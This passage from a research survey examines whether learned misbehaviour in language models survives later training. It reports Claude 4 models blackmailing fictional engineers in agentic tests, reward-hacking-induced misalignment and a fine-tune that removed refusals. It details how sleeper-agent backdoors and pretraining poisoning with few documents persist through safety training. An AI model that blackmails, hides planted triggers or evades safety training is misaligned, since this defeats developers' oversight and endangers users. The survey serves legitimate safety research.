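The difference could have arisen because the models associated agentic tasks with the reward hacking they had practised there, or because the safety training did not cover such tasks. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, provide evidence that a gap in coverage can be enough. They investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers in agentic tests. Nearly all the relevant safety training had consisted of chats without tools. They considered whether faulty training data or rewards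 had encouraged the behaviour, but concluded that this gap was the main cause because it let the model rely on expectations about AI from its pretraining text.

A model can behave well in chats and badly in agentic tests without having learned the bad behaviour from fine-tuning. To attribute the difference to reward hacking, researchers need a comparison model that received the same safety training but never learned to reward hack.

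Each test's sensitivity before the correction also matters. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reproduced the first stage of the Anthropic experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They measured misalignment soon after the models learned to hack, with no safety training in between. One copy of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was misaligned in 65% of trials of a test called Frame Colleague, but in 2.5% of its answers to general questions like those of Betley and colleagues. For a second copy, trained with a different random seed, the rates were 39% and 3.5%.

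Not all of this misalignment came from reward hacking, because a control model that could not hack also became slightly more misaligned. But general questions revealed very little misalignment even before any correction. If a model's misalignment score on such a test is only 2.5% before safety training, a later score of zero is weak evidence that the training worked.

### Conditional behaviours in released models

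Ordinary training data can create unintended cues. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers assemble this data from many datasets, each with its own formatting and phrasing. A model can learn to associate those superficial features with a behaviour. For example, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. It evidently knew the sum, but something about the question triggered a tendency to contradict the user.

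They traced several such failures to particular patterns in the supervised fine-tuning data of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers have published all of its training data. The failures remained in the finished model after further training that included reinforcement learning. This later training was not meant to correct them, so it is less surprising that they remained than it would be if the developers had tried to remove them.

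OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) follows one conditional behaviour through several releases. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI traced this to training for a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select and which had its own system prompt. A reward meant to encourage this personality tended to score answers higher when they mentioned the creatures.

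ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, which is set by a system prompt, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a response with that prompt therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as one without it. However, mentions in responses without the prompt also rose during training, by nearly the same proportion as mentions in responses with it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often because users had lost access to the strongest cue. Anyone who tracked only the total number of mentions could have mistaken this drop for the model losing the habit. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and its supervised fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI believes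 that such data, some of it written by earlier models, can reinforce a habit and spread it to new contexts. The company added an instruction to its coding tool Codex to discourage the habit, and users can reverse the effect by deleting that instruction.

The goblin case shows that later training can strengthen a conditional behaviour as well as weaken it, if examples of that behaviour end up in the new data. The goblin metaphors were harmless, though, and no one had labelled them as correct or incorrect.

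A behaviour can also fade in one part of a model's output and persist in another. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes stray characters from non-Latin scripts in the middle of English text. They became more common during training, then declined in the answers users see but not in the reasoning the model writes beforehand. This illustrates why a test should cover reasoning as well as final answers, though it is not evidence about a learned error, because Anthropic does not trace the characters to any training data.

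### When no cue has an effect

If a model gives misaligned answers to prompts with a cue but not to control prompts without it, that is good evidence that the behaviour remains. Finding no misaligned answers with the cue is much weaker evidence that the behaviour has gone, because a model that gives hundreds of harmless answers under one coding prompt may still misbehave under a different one.

Insecure code with an educational framing appeared to cause no broad misalignment in the original study, but that result depended on the choice of test prompts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the same data and also found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they presented the questions as material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either condition.

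GPT-4o responded differently to the same data. Its misalignment was 0.3% with the classroom framing and 0.4% with the questions embedded in a web application template. It may have learned almost no conditional misalignment, or it may respond to a cue that the researchers did not try.

A test prompt can closely resemble the training prompt and still fail to reveal misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues studied inoculation prompting, a technique that adds an instruction to the bad training examples so that the user or developer appears to have requested the bad behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, under a system prompt that asked for obviously incorrect answers. When they later tested the model on general questions with that exact prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned. With two similar prompts, which asked for "obvious" or "right"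 answers to trivia, none were.

Other cues were hard to foresee. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to answer personal questions as Adolf Hitler under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most copies of the model rarely or never called themselves Hitler. Many did when told never to adopt any unexpected characters, the opposite of the training instruction. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never did and others did 90% of the time, although the copies differed only in their random seed. In models trained with another inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases of that prompt brought the persona back. A list of cues that works for one model may therefore not work for another.

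A developer who has the incorrect training data can look through it for cues to test. Otherwise, an automated search may help. SURF, a method by Murray and colleagues, starts from a description of an unwanted behaviour and a large collection of prompt features, such as a language, a subject or a required format. One language model writes prompts that combine up to five of these features, and another scores the tested model's answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for answers further from the desired behaviour. Features from high-scoring prompts are more likely to be used in the next round. A typical search tries 360 prompts per round for up to 20 rounds, and the researchers run about 15 searches in parallel.

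When Murray and colleagues searched for prompts that cause unjustified refusals, all 75 of the final prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 produced one, compared with 1% of those for Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search selected prompts for causing failures, these rates don't estimate how often users would see an unjustified refusal. The researchers found few cases of unnecessary mathematical reasoning, and note that the models may handle it well or the search may be less effective at finding it. They took the prompt features from Tülu 3's training data, so the search could miss cues specific to another model's data.

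Once researchers find a cue, training on it can make the test less informative. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined temptations much like those in their agentic tests. The misalignment rate on these tests fell from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining. Results on a broader set of automated tests did not improve as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training had included similar scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

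A much smaller dataset, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, reduced misalignment on the agentic tests just as much and gave the best overall result on the broader tests. Because this dataset did not resemble the agentic tests, a low misalignment score on them was better evidence that the model had changed generally. A developer who has found several cues could likewise leave some out of the correction data and use them only for testing.

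## Planted trigger behaviours under later clean training

Researchers searching for unplanned cues can miss the one that matters, so some plant the cue themselves, for instance by teaching a model to switch from English to German whenever a nonsense phrase appears. Security researchers call the planted response a backdoor and the phrase its trigger. Most of their studies assess what an attacker could do, but they also measure retention unusually well. Running the same prompts with and without the trigger gives an exact test of whether the trigger still works, and a model without the planted behaviour almost never responds to the trigger by accident.

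A trigger also protects the behaviour from later training. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so the model seldom trains on a correct answer to a triggered prompt. In the two-answer calculation, the constant *a* includes how strongly a correct example influences the behaviour. For clean text and a planted trigger, *a* should be close to zero, and any fading is mostly a side effect of training on other things.

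In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents*. They planted trigger behaviours in Anthropic's Claude models, then applied supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. The behaviours could survive all three, more so in larger models. Later work found limits to this persistence. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two studies in which ordinary training made smaller models forget their triggers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes another study, in which researchers planted behaviours during pretraining. Gibberish output survived later safety training, but compliance with harmful requests mostly did not, possibly because safety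 training directly opposes harmful compliance and rarely deals with gibberish.

### The number of bad examples and their share

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for the larger ones. They added a fixed number of documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. With 250 such documents, the behaviour took hold at every size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. These documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest one's. With 100 documents, the behaviour did not take hold.

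Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The success rate fitted the formula

rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the total number of examples and β the number of bad ones. According to this formula, a dataset 100 times as large needs only three or four more bad examples to produce the same rate. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas might fit the same data.

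The mixture calculation ties the error rate to the share of wrong answers only when the prompt contains no cue that the answer will be wrong. A trigger is a perfect cue, so a clean example without it gives the model almost no information about how to answer a triggered prompt. Adding clean data therefore lowers the share of bad examples without training against the triggered behaviour.

The result therefore applies only to dilution with data that neither demonstrate nor correct the behaviour. In the fine-tuning experiment, each bad example had a counterpart in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger, and the researchers varied only the amount of harmless data. No dataset contained correct answers to triggered prompts. When correct and incorrect examples answer the same prompts, as in Krestnikov's small transformers, the proportion of each matters a great deal.

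### How fast clean training wears the behaviour down

Souly and colleagues trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, using three different mixtures of clean and bad data. To measure how the behaviour decayed, they continued pretraining all three versions on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rates started near 100% and declined slowly, at different rates. One version fell faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so their ranking depended on when it was measured. The researchers decline to say what made a version durable because they had only three curves.

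In another run, they trained Pythia on five batches of bad examples near the end of pretraining, then on clean text for about 1,000 steps. The rate of the planted behaviour fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On such a curve, the rate drops as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000, so a short test makes the behaviour seem to disappear much faster than it does.

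Clean training also made the behaviour more specific to the trigger. At first, the model sometimes switched to German after a phrase that only resembled the trigger. This soon faded, while the response to the real trigger declined slowly. Benign data can similarly confine emergent misalignment to prompts that contain a cue.

Fine-tuned Llama models eventually lost the behaviour. When all the bad examples came at the start, the success rate was close to zero after 100,000 clean examples, regardless of how many bad examples the model had seen. Wang and colleagues needed only 140 correct examples to remove nearly all of GPT-4o's broad misalignment on general questions. The two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but one would expect a gap in this direction if clean data barely affect a triggered behaviour.

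### A full post-training pipeline

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a planted behaviour survives the training that developers do between pretraining and release. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% taught a harmful action in response to a trigger. They then trained them further on only clean data, using supervised fine-tuning, preference training (which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones) and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

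The researchers compared an ordinary trigger, which can occur naturally in a user's request, with a string that almost never occurs in normal text. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt and counted the prompts for which at least one answer contained the harmful action. This measure suits a security test, because an attacker may need only one success, but it gives much higher figures than the rate per answer. The table shows both for the largest model, in percent.

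| Trigger and measure | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, at least 1 of 32 | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Ordinary, per answer | 3.8 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 50.9 |
| Rare, at least 1 of 32 | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |
| Rare, per answer | 0.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The sharp rise after supervised fine-tuning does not mean that clean data taught the harmful action, since models pretrained without the planted documents never produced it. Hu and colleagues explain that a pretrained model cannot show the behaviour in the test because it has not yet learned the chat format. The experiment therefore has no usable starting value for a retention curve. Supervised fine-tuning may have weakened the behaviour considerably while making what remained of it visible.

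The flat rates afterwards are weaker evidence of durability than they appear. Preference training took about 220 steps, compared with about 11,000 for supervised fine-tuning, and its learning rate was 40 times lower. Reinforcement learning used 200 tasks. None of these stages was designed to oppose the planted action.

The difference between the triggers is also hard to interpret because they appeared in different kinds of tasks, which may account for part of the gap. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where the harmful action looked fairly natural. The rare one appeared in text attached to unrelated tasks, and the researchers had excluded requests for downloads or installations.

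### Model size, description and demonstration

Hu and colleagues trained some models on documents that described the rule in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact about how such systems work, and others on sample conversations that demonstrated it. All the figures in the previous table come from models trained on the descriptions. The next table gives the percentage of prompts with at least one harmful answer among 32, measured at the end of the pipeline.

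| Parameters | Ordinary, described | Ordinary, demonstrated | Rare, described | Rare, demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 3.2 | 10.5 | 0.0 |

Larger models showed the behaviour more often, though results for the same size varied widely. Across three random seeds, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% with the ordinary trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training, but the larger models may instead have learned it better to begin with. With the ordinary trigger, most of the difference between sizes was present after supervised fine-tuning, and each size then kept over 90% of its rate through the last two stages.

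It is similarly unclear why descriptions held up better than demonstrations. According to Hu and colleagues, demonstrations teach a response pattern that clean conversations easily overwrite, while descriptions teach a belief that those conversations never correct. But the demonstrations used chat formats that differed from the test format, so the models may have failed to transfer the behaviour rather than forgotten it. The descriptions were also written in more varied styles, which could explain some of their advantage.

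De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, give some evidence that training on documents helps a behaviour survive later fine-tuning, though the behaviour they studied had no trigger. Their Qwen3-32B models had learned to answer from a particular philosophical perspective. Later benign fine-tuning could erase this behaviour from the outputs while leaving general ability intact. The behaviour survived better in a model trained first on documents about the perspective than in one trained only on example answers.

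### Later training on a second behaviour

A planted behaviour can also change into something else. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using Qwen3-8B as an agent with access to email, files and a bank account. They trained it to announce that it had noticed a trigger and then carry out a harmful action, so that they could score recognition and action separately. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary examples mixed with a second planted behaviour that had a different trigger and action. A defender who does not know the first trigger might use this method to try to overwrite the first behaviour.

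They ran 115 such experiments. In 15, the second behaviour did not take hold. The other 100 ended as follows:

| What happened to the first behaviour | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Disappeared from the outputs | 56 |
| Trigger still recognised, original action gone | 19 |
| Persisted | 15 |
| Weakened | 10 |

The often-quoted 56% therefore refers to these 100 experiments. It does not show what clean data alone would do, because the later training always included a second planted behaviour. Huang, Puri and colleagues call the 56 cases "erased", but they classified them by the models' outputs, which could look the same if the behaviour were only suppressed.

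In eight of the 19 cases where recognition outlasted the action, the old trigger set off the new action at least half the time. This was more common when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names. Triggers of the same type shared one announcement, so the second round of training could attach a new action to a recognition the model already had, and it also trained the model to keep making that announcement. The nine cases with triggers of different types are therefore the clearest evidence that recognition can outlast the action, because the later data did not train the model to keep announcing the first trigger.

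Huang, Puri and colleagues then trained models to behave normally when the second trigger appeared. This also removed most of what was left of the first behaviour, whose success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with one version of this training and in 14 of 18 with another. For one corrected model, they also estimated which words the activations at each layer promote. The model responded normally to a prompt with the original trigger, but words related to the trigger still ranked among the top ten at intermediate layers. This looks like suppression, though a single example cannot show how common it is.

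Behaviours were harder to remove when the researchers had planted two to four of them together. Later training on another behaviour removed only 28 of these 78 behaviours (36%). Persistence may also depend on the examples used to teach a behaviour. The researchers took five behaviours that had persisted strongly and taught them again with examples written by a different language model. The new versions worked equally well at first, but later training removed four of the five. Some would probably have done worse on a second attempt anyway, because the researchers had picked these five for their persistence.

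### How far the results apply to ordinary errors

A model that has learned to write insecure code does so on ordinary coding requests, which later training on secure code will cover. Each correct example then trains directly against the error, whereas clean text mostly lacks the trigger for a planted behaviour. Retention rates from trigger experiments therefore probably overstate how long a habit of writing insecure code lasts.

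Results from training on data that does oppose the planted behaviour support this. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 Turbo models that switched to German after a trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples reduced the trigger's success rate to below 30%, though not to zero.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, first taught two models to choose a wrong option when a hint in a multiple-choice question pointed to it. For the later clean training, they used 1,000 other questions that also contained such hints, but paired each question with sound reasoning and the right answer. The table shows how often a hint switched a model from the correct answer to the wrong one it suggested.

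| Model | Original | After planting | After correction | After unrelated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.1% | 70.3% | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.8% | 71.9% | 3.9% | 4.5% |

The correction left both models less susceptible to hints than they had been before the planting. The last column shows the rate after training on 6,000 more examples of reasoning on other subjects. In GPT-OSS-20B, the rate rose again but was still less than half that of the original model. The increase may be a return of the model's original susceptibility to hints rather than of the planted habit.

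Trigger experiments are more relevant when an ordinary error has become tied to a cue that the correction data lack, as in conditional misalignment. For example, training on secure code in one format might do little to correct insecure answers that depend on another format. The comparison is still imperfect because researchers usually train a planted behaviour to a success rate near 100% and include contrasting examples that confine it to the trigger. An accidental error seldom comes with such contrasts, so it is likely to spread to more kinds of prompt, where training on ordinary correct data can affect it.

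## Relearning experiments and the speed of recovery

Test prompts reveal a hidden behaviour only if they contain the right cue. Relearning experiments avoid this problem by training the model on the behaviour again and measuring how much its earlier training speeds up learning. This speedup, called relearning savings, suggests that the model had retained something of the behaviour. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus first described such savings in people in 1885.

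The usual measure for a language model starts from the log-odds of the answer in question. If L(u) is their value after u updates of retraining, the savings, S, are the average gain over the first few updates minus the average gain of a matched control, which never learned the answer:

S = average of [L(u) − L(0)], taught − average of [L(u) − L(0)], control

A positive S means the taught model improves faster. The formula subtracts each model's starting level, so being ahead when retraining begins does not by itself count as savings.

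### Three possible reasons for a fast recovery

Suppose a model learns to write insecure code from 300 insecure examples, stops after training on secure examples, and then relearns the habit from only 30 insecure ones. Part of the habit may have survived the correction. Alternatively, the model may only have become familiar with the format of the coding requests, which the secure examples shared. Or the habit may be easy to learn under the new training settings, so that any model would pick it up from 30 examples. The two counts are consistent with all three explanations, which the following controls can separate.

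| Explanation | Control | Result that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| The task is easy | A model never taught the answer, retrained in the same way | The control learns more slowly |
| The format is familiar | A model trained on the same format and vocabulary, but not on the answer | The control learns more slowly |
| Knowledge survived | Test questions whose answers the retraining data leave out | The model still gets them wrong |

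The last control works well for separate facts, since a model cannot learn one person's birthday from another's. It works badly for a general habit, because training on insecure answers to some requests can teach a model to answer others insecurely. For habits, the best comparison is a model with the same later training but no earlier exposure. In the financial advice experiments, the good-bad-good cycles provide this comparison for the bad-good-bad ones, because after two phases the model has had the same good-then-bad training without the earlier bad phase.

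### Invented facts with three histories

The most careful measurement of savings comes from Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, who taught 576 invented facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model. Each fact linked a made-up name to one of eight possible answers. Zhou discarded any fact whose answer the model already ranked first, then gave the model one of three histories for each remaining fact:

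| History | What the model read |
|---|---|
| Taught | Myrorak's element is zoridium, and its registry code is R-alpha |
| Control | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha, and Dalooq's element is zoridium |
| Wrong answer | Myrorak's element is queltrium, and its registry code is R-alpha |

The control model's training data therefore contained the name, the answer and the sentence style as often as the taught model's, but never linked Myrorak to zoridium. Zhou rotated each fact through the training histories in different copies of the model, so that each fact served as its own control.

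All copies then trained on the same stream of new facts, with no reminders of the old ones. After 100 steps, Zhou retrained the copies on two statements of the correct fact, one fact at a time, with a fresh optimiser for each. The savings are averages over measurements after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates, on phrasings not used in the retraining. The results cover 192 facts that Zhou had set aside while choosing the settings. The first row gives the results of the main experiment, and the other rows come from a repeat with all three histories.

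| Comparison | Savings (nats) | Runs clearly above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Taught against control | 0.177 | 3 of 3 |
| Taught against control, repeat | 0.170 | 2 of 3 |
| Wrong answer against control | −0.002 | 0 of 3 |
| Taught against wrong answer | 0.171 | 3 of 3 |

An extra 0.177 nats raises the odds of an answer by about 19%, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 54%. Zhou also converted the savings into updates. The taught model needed about 0.69 fewer updates than the control to give the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and a typical fact that the model had never seen needed 3.7 to 4.0 updates to reach the same probability. Earlier teaching therefore saved about 18% of the updates needed to teach a new fact. This percentage is less certain than the figure in nats because it depends on a separate set of facts and on interpolation between the measurements at two and four updates,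 and because the saving could have been zero in one of the three runs.

The wrong-answer history tested whether familiarity with the question produced the savings. Those models had already been trained to answer the question about Myrorak's element, so if familiarity were the cause, they should also have learned the correct answer faster than the control. They did not, but the competing answer may have slowed them down and cancelled a real benefit, so Zhou does not claim that familiarity has no effect.

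Because the facts are invented, "correct" here only means that the answer matches the retraining data. A model that learned a false statement and was then trained on other things should therefore also relearn that statement slightly faster. The wrong-answer result is closer to the case of a developer correcting an error. It suggests that a model that has learned the wrong answer to a question does not learn the right one any faster as a result.

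### Incomplete forgetting and the rebound

When retraining began, the taught model had not fully forgotten. Its log-odds for the correct answer were still 0.38 to 0.43 nats above the control's, a gap more than twice as large as the savings. Subtracting the starting level does not fully correct for this gap, because the speed of learning can depend on where a model starts. Before any forgetting, for example, the savings were −4.89 nats, because the taught model had learned the facts so well that it had little left to gain.

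Zhou used two statistical adjustments to estimate the savings for facts on which the two histories started at the same level. The savings stayed positive under both adjustments, and one raised them to between 0.22 and 0.26 nats. These estimates are reliable only if enough facts started at similar levels in the two histories.

Zhou tried to make the model forget more by training it on wrong answers at a higher learning rate, but this did not help. The gap shrank to 0.09 nats only because the model had stopped working and was guessing in both histories. Zhou had also planned to wait until the two histories gave equivalent outputs, but the chosen margin was too strict for any model to meet. Even two models with the same history differed by more than this margin if their random seeds differed.

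The gap was smallest between about steps 75 and 125, then widened again later in the stream, although the model saw none of the old facts. Zhou had earlier checked only widely spaced points, missed this low, and placed the minimum at step 250, where the gap was 1.1 to 1.5 nats. A retention curve with few checkpoints could miss a similar dip and rebound in a learned error. Despite these changes in the gap, the savings stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 nats from step 50 to step 250, so forgetting measured from the model's outputs poorly predicted how fast it would relearn.

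Zhou notes that the experiment used only one small model, full fine-tuning and three random seeds, and that a model may store invented facts differently from facts it picks up naturally. The results also don't show where in the network the surviving trace is.

### A lost language in speech models

A second experiment measured savings after much more complete forgetting. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on German, then switched them abruptly to French to imitate children adopted into another country. Within 4,000 updates, the models' accuracy at predicting the next piece of German text fell to 25.9%, almost the same as with scrambled audio (25.4%).

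The researchers trained models on German, then on French for a long time, and then on German again. In the last stage, these models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had previously learned only French. That comparison rules out German being easy to learn as the explanation, but any early experience of a second language might have helped. The researchers therefore also tested models that had switched from English to French. The German-first models still needed 12.8% fewer steps than those, so most of the advantage came from having learned German before.

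Plantinga and colleagues then swapped groups of layers between German-first and French-only models. The advantage shrank most when they swapped the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound. They argue that later training tends to preserve these features because all the later layers depend on them. In Luo and colleagues' work with an artificial grammar, however, most of the relearning advantage disappeared after long fine-tuning. The deleted rules were no longer useful to that network, whereas the features a model learns from German speech may still be useful for French.

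### Spurious forgetting

Some apparent forgetting happens so fast that lost knowledge is unlikely to explain it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, including their birthdays, universities and employers, and then taught it to answer questions about them. They next trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps.

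To find out whether the model still knew the old facts, the researchers retrained copies of it on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The retraining contained none of the tested answers, so a model that had lost them would have scored close to zero. A copy saved at the end of the second task, when accuracy on the old questions was 11%, recovered to 96%. This is strong evidence that the facts had survived. It is only weak evidence about the speed of recovery, because the retraining set contained at least 150,000 examples.

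Zheng and colleagues describe performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. (The term does not refer to human values here.) On their account, the new questions disrupted the way the model retrieved the old facts, and retraining repaired it.

They looked for supporting evidence by measuring the angles between the weight changes from different stages of training. The first 150 steps on the new people changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the original question training had. Together with a sharp rise in the loss on the old questions, this suggests that those steps undid the earlier training. Later steps moved the weights in very different directions, especially in the bottom layers, which process the input first. They also proved that, in a simplified network of linear layers, changes at right angles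 to the existing weights shift the outputs at right angles to the old outputs, which could leave the old information intact.

The internal representations gave similar evidence. Their main direction of variation shifted during the first 150 steps and again later, but the two shifts nearly cancelled out over the whole second task. This comparison is less direct than the recovery test, and it can't show that every individual fact was preserved because it follows only the largest pattern in the representations.

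To reduce forgetting, the researchers froze the bottom layers and the input embeddings (the vectors that represent each token) while the model learned about the new people. Accuracy on the old questions then ended at 44% instead of 11%. None of four established methods exceeded 23% while keeping accuracy on the new questions above 99%. Mixing in 20% of the old data raised accuracy on the old questions to 77%, but the developer must have kept that data.

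Freezing layers also limits what a model can learn. When the researchers edited facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fewer edits succeeded if the bottom three or six layers were frozen throughout. Freezing the same layers while correcting an error might also weaken the correction, though the study did not test this.

### Recovery of safety behaviour

Safety behaviour can return after very little training. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten epochs on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent, and the share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100% to zero. Ten epochs on ten refusals then brought that share back to about 99%.

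The recovery figures alone don't establish that the safety training survived. The test contained only harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would also have scored 100%. Even a model with no safety training may easily learn to refuse from ten examples. Training such a model on the same ten refusals would test this, and testing the recovered model on harmless requests would show whether it could still tell them from harmful ones.

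An earlier study, *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024), found similar recoveries on other safety tasks. It fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on a safety task, such as recognising toxic statements or avoiding social stereotypes, and then on science or common-sense questions. Accuracy on the stereotype task fell from 98% to 51% after fine-tuning on one set of common-sense questions. When the safety task came second, accuracy on the science or common-sense questions fell by at most 17 percentage points.

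Retraining on either 5% of the safety examples or the full set for five steps then restored accuracy almost completely. The 5% figure understates the training involved, because the model trained on those roughly 110 examples for 100 steps. With the reported overall batch size of 128, it saw each example more than 100 times. Five steps, or 640 examples, is better evidence of a quick recovery, but the study did not compare this with how fast a model new to the task would learn it. A change of answer format is unlikely to explain the large loss on the stereotype task, because the common-sense questions that followed it used the same multiple-choice format.

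The losses were uneven across social groups. After each of the three sets of later questions, the model's ability to recognise toxic statements declined most for statements about Muslims, and statements about Jewish people and Native Americans were also among the five worst affected of 13 groups. In the most extreme case, the worst-affected group's loss was about 48 percentage points, compared with an average of 38.

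Ung and colleagues offer an explanation for the differences between tasks, but not for those between groups. When training on a task ends, the model's weights lie near a low point of the loss. If later training moves them a distance d, the loss on the first task rises by at most about

½ · ρ · d²

where ρ is the steepest curvature around that low point. The same movement does more damage in a narrow valley than in a wide one. Two of the three safety tasks ended in much narrower valleys than the other tasks, and curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting, although with only six tasks.

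The researchers did not measure curvature separately for each group. They balanced the fine-tuning data, so a shortage of fine-tuning examples about Muslims can't explain the gap. The groups may differ in how much the model learned about them in pretraining or in how difficult their examples are, but the researchers tested neither possibility.

### Harmless text that restores removed content

Fast recovery is a problem for machine unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen content, such as private information, from a model. Several studies have found that the removed content can return after fine-tuning on harmless text that does not contain it. Earlier work mostly attributed this to the harmless text sharing a topic with the removed content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that similar sentence structure between the two matters more.

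Researchers started with a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, and removed ten of the authors by three methods. One was gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less probable. They then tried to bring back the removed authors' full names with two kinds of harmless data. The first kind consisted of other questions about the same authors, such as where a named author was born. The second consisted of questions about different authors' full names, in nearly the same words as the removed questions.

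The table shows how often the model produced the removed names in one comparison.

| Retraining steps | Same authors, other questions | Other authors, same kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

The first kind of data failed even though its questions contained the authors' names. As a control, the researchers gave both kinds to a model that had never learned about the ten authors. This control model never produced any of the names, so the harmless data had not supplied the answers and the unlearned model must still have held them.

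This control does not show that sentence structure caused the difference between the two datasets, because the questions about the same authors came from material the researchers had removed, while the questions about other authors came from material they had tried to keep. Training on the questions about other authors may have worked partly because it repeated something the model was meant to remember.

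A second experiment avoids this problem. After removing knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B, Yoon and colleagues retrained the model either on descriptions of the series or on questions about other fictional worlds, worded like the test questions. The descriptions contained at least partial answers to five of the ten test questions, but training on them had little effect. Training on the questions, about characters such as Frodo Baggins and Sherlock Holmes, restored much of the lost performance. However, the descriptions were written as prose, so practice in answering short questions may have mattered as much as sentence structure.

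The researchers also found that unlearning had mostly made the stock opening of the answer ("The full name of the author is") less probable and had affected the names much less. When they supplied the opening, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Training on other authors' names restored the opening, and the model then produced the removed names again. The knowledge had survived, and a familiar format made it accessible again, so two of the three explanations for fast recovery were true in this case.

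To prevent this, they reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, so that suppressing one stock phrase was no longer enough. After 50 steps of this unlearning, neither later training on similar questions nor supplying the opening of the answer recovered any of the names. The model also kept more of its knowledge of the other authors.

Teaching the model a replacement answer gave weaker protection. Models trained to decline the questions stopped producing the names sooner than unlearned models did, but regained nearly all the names within a few steps of retraining. Ordinary corrections also teach a replacement answer, so a model corrected with secure code might return to insecure code after harmless fine-tuning on similarly worded requests, particularly if all the secure examples shared one format.

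## Which learned behaviours last: effects of their content and first training

Two behaviours can be equally strong when fine-tuning ends and then fade at very different rates under the same later training. The rates depend partly on what the model learned and how it first learned it. Some of the clearest evidence comes from image classifiers trained on a few wrong labels.

### Why networks forget wrong labels first

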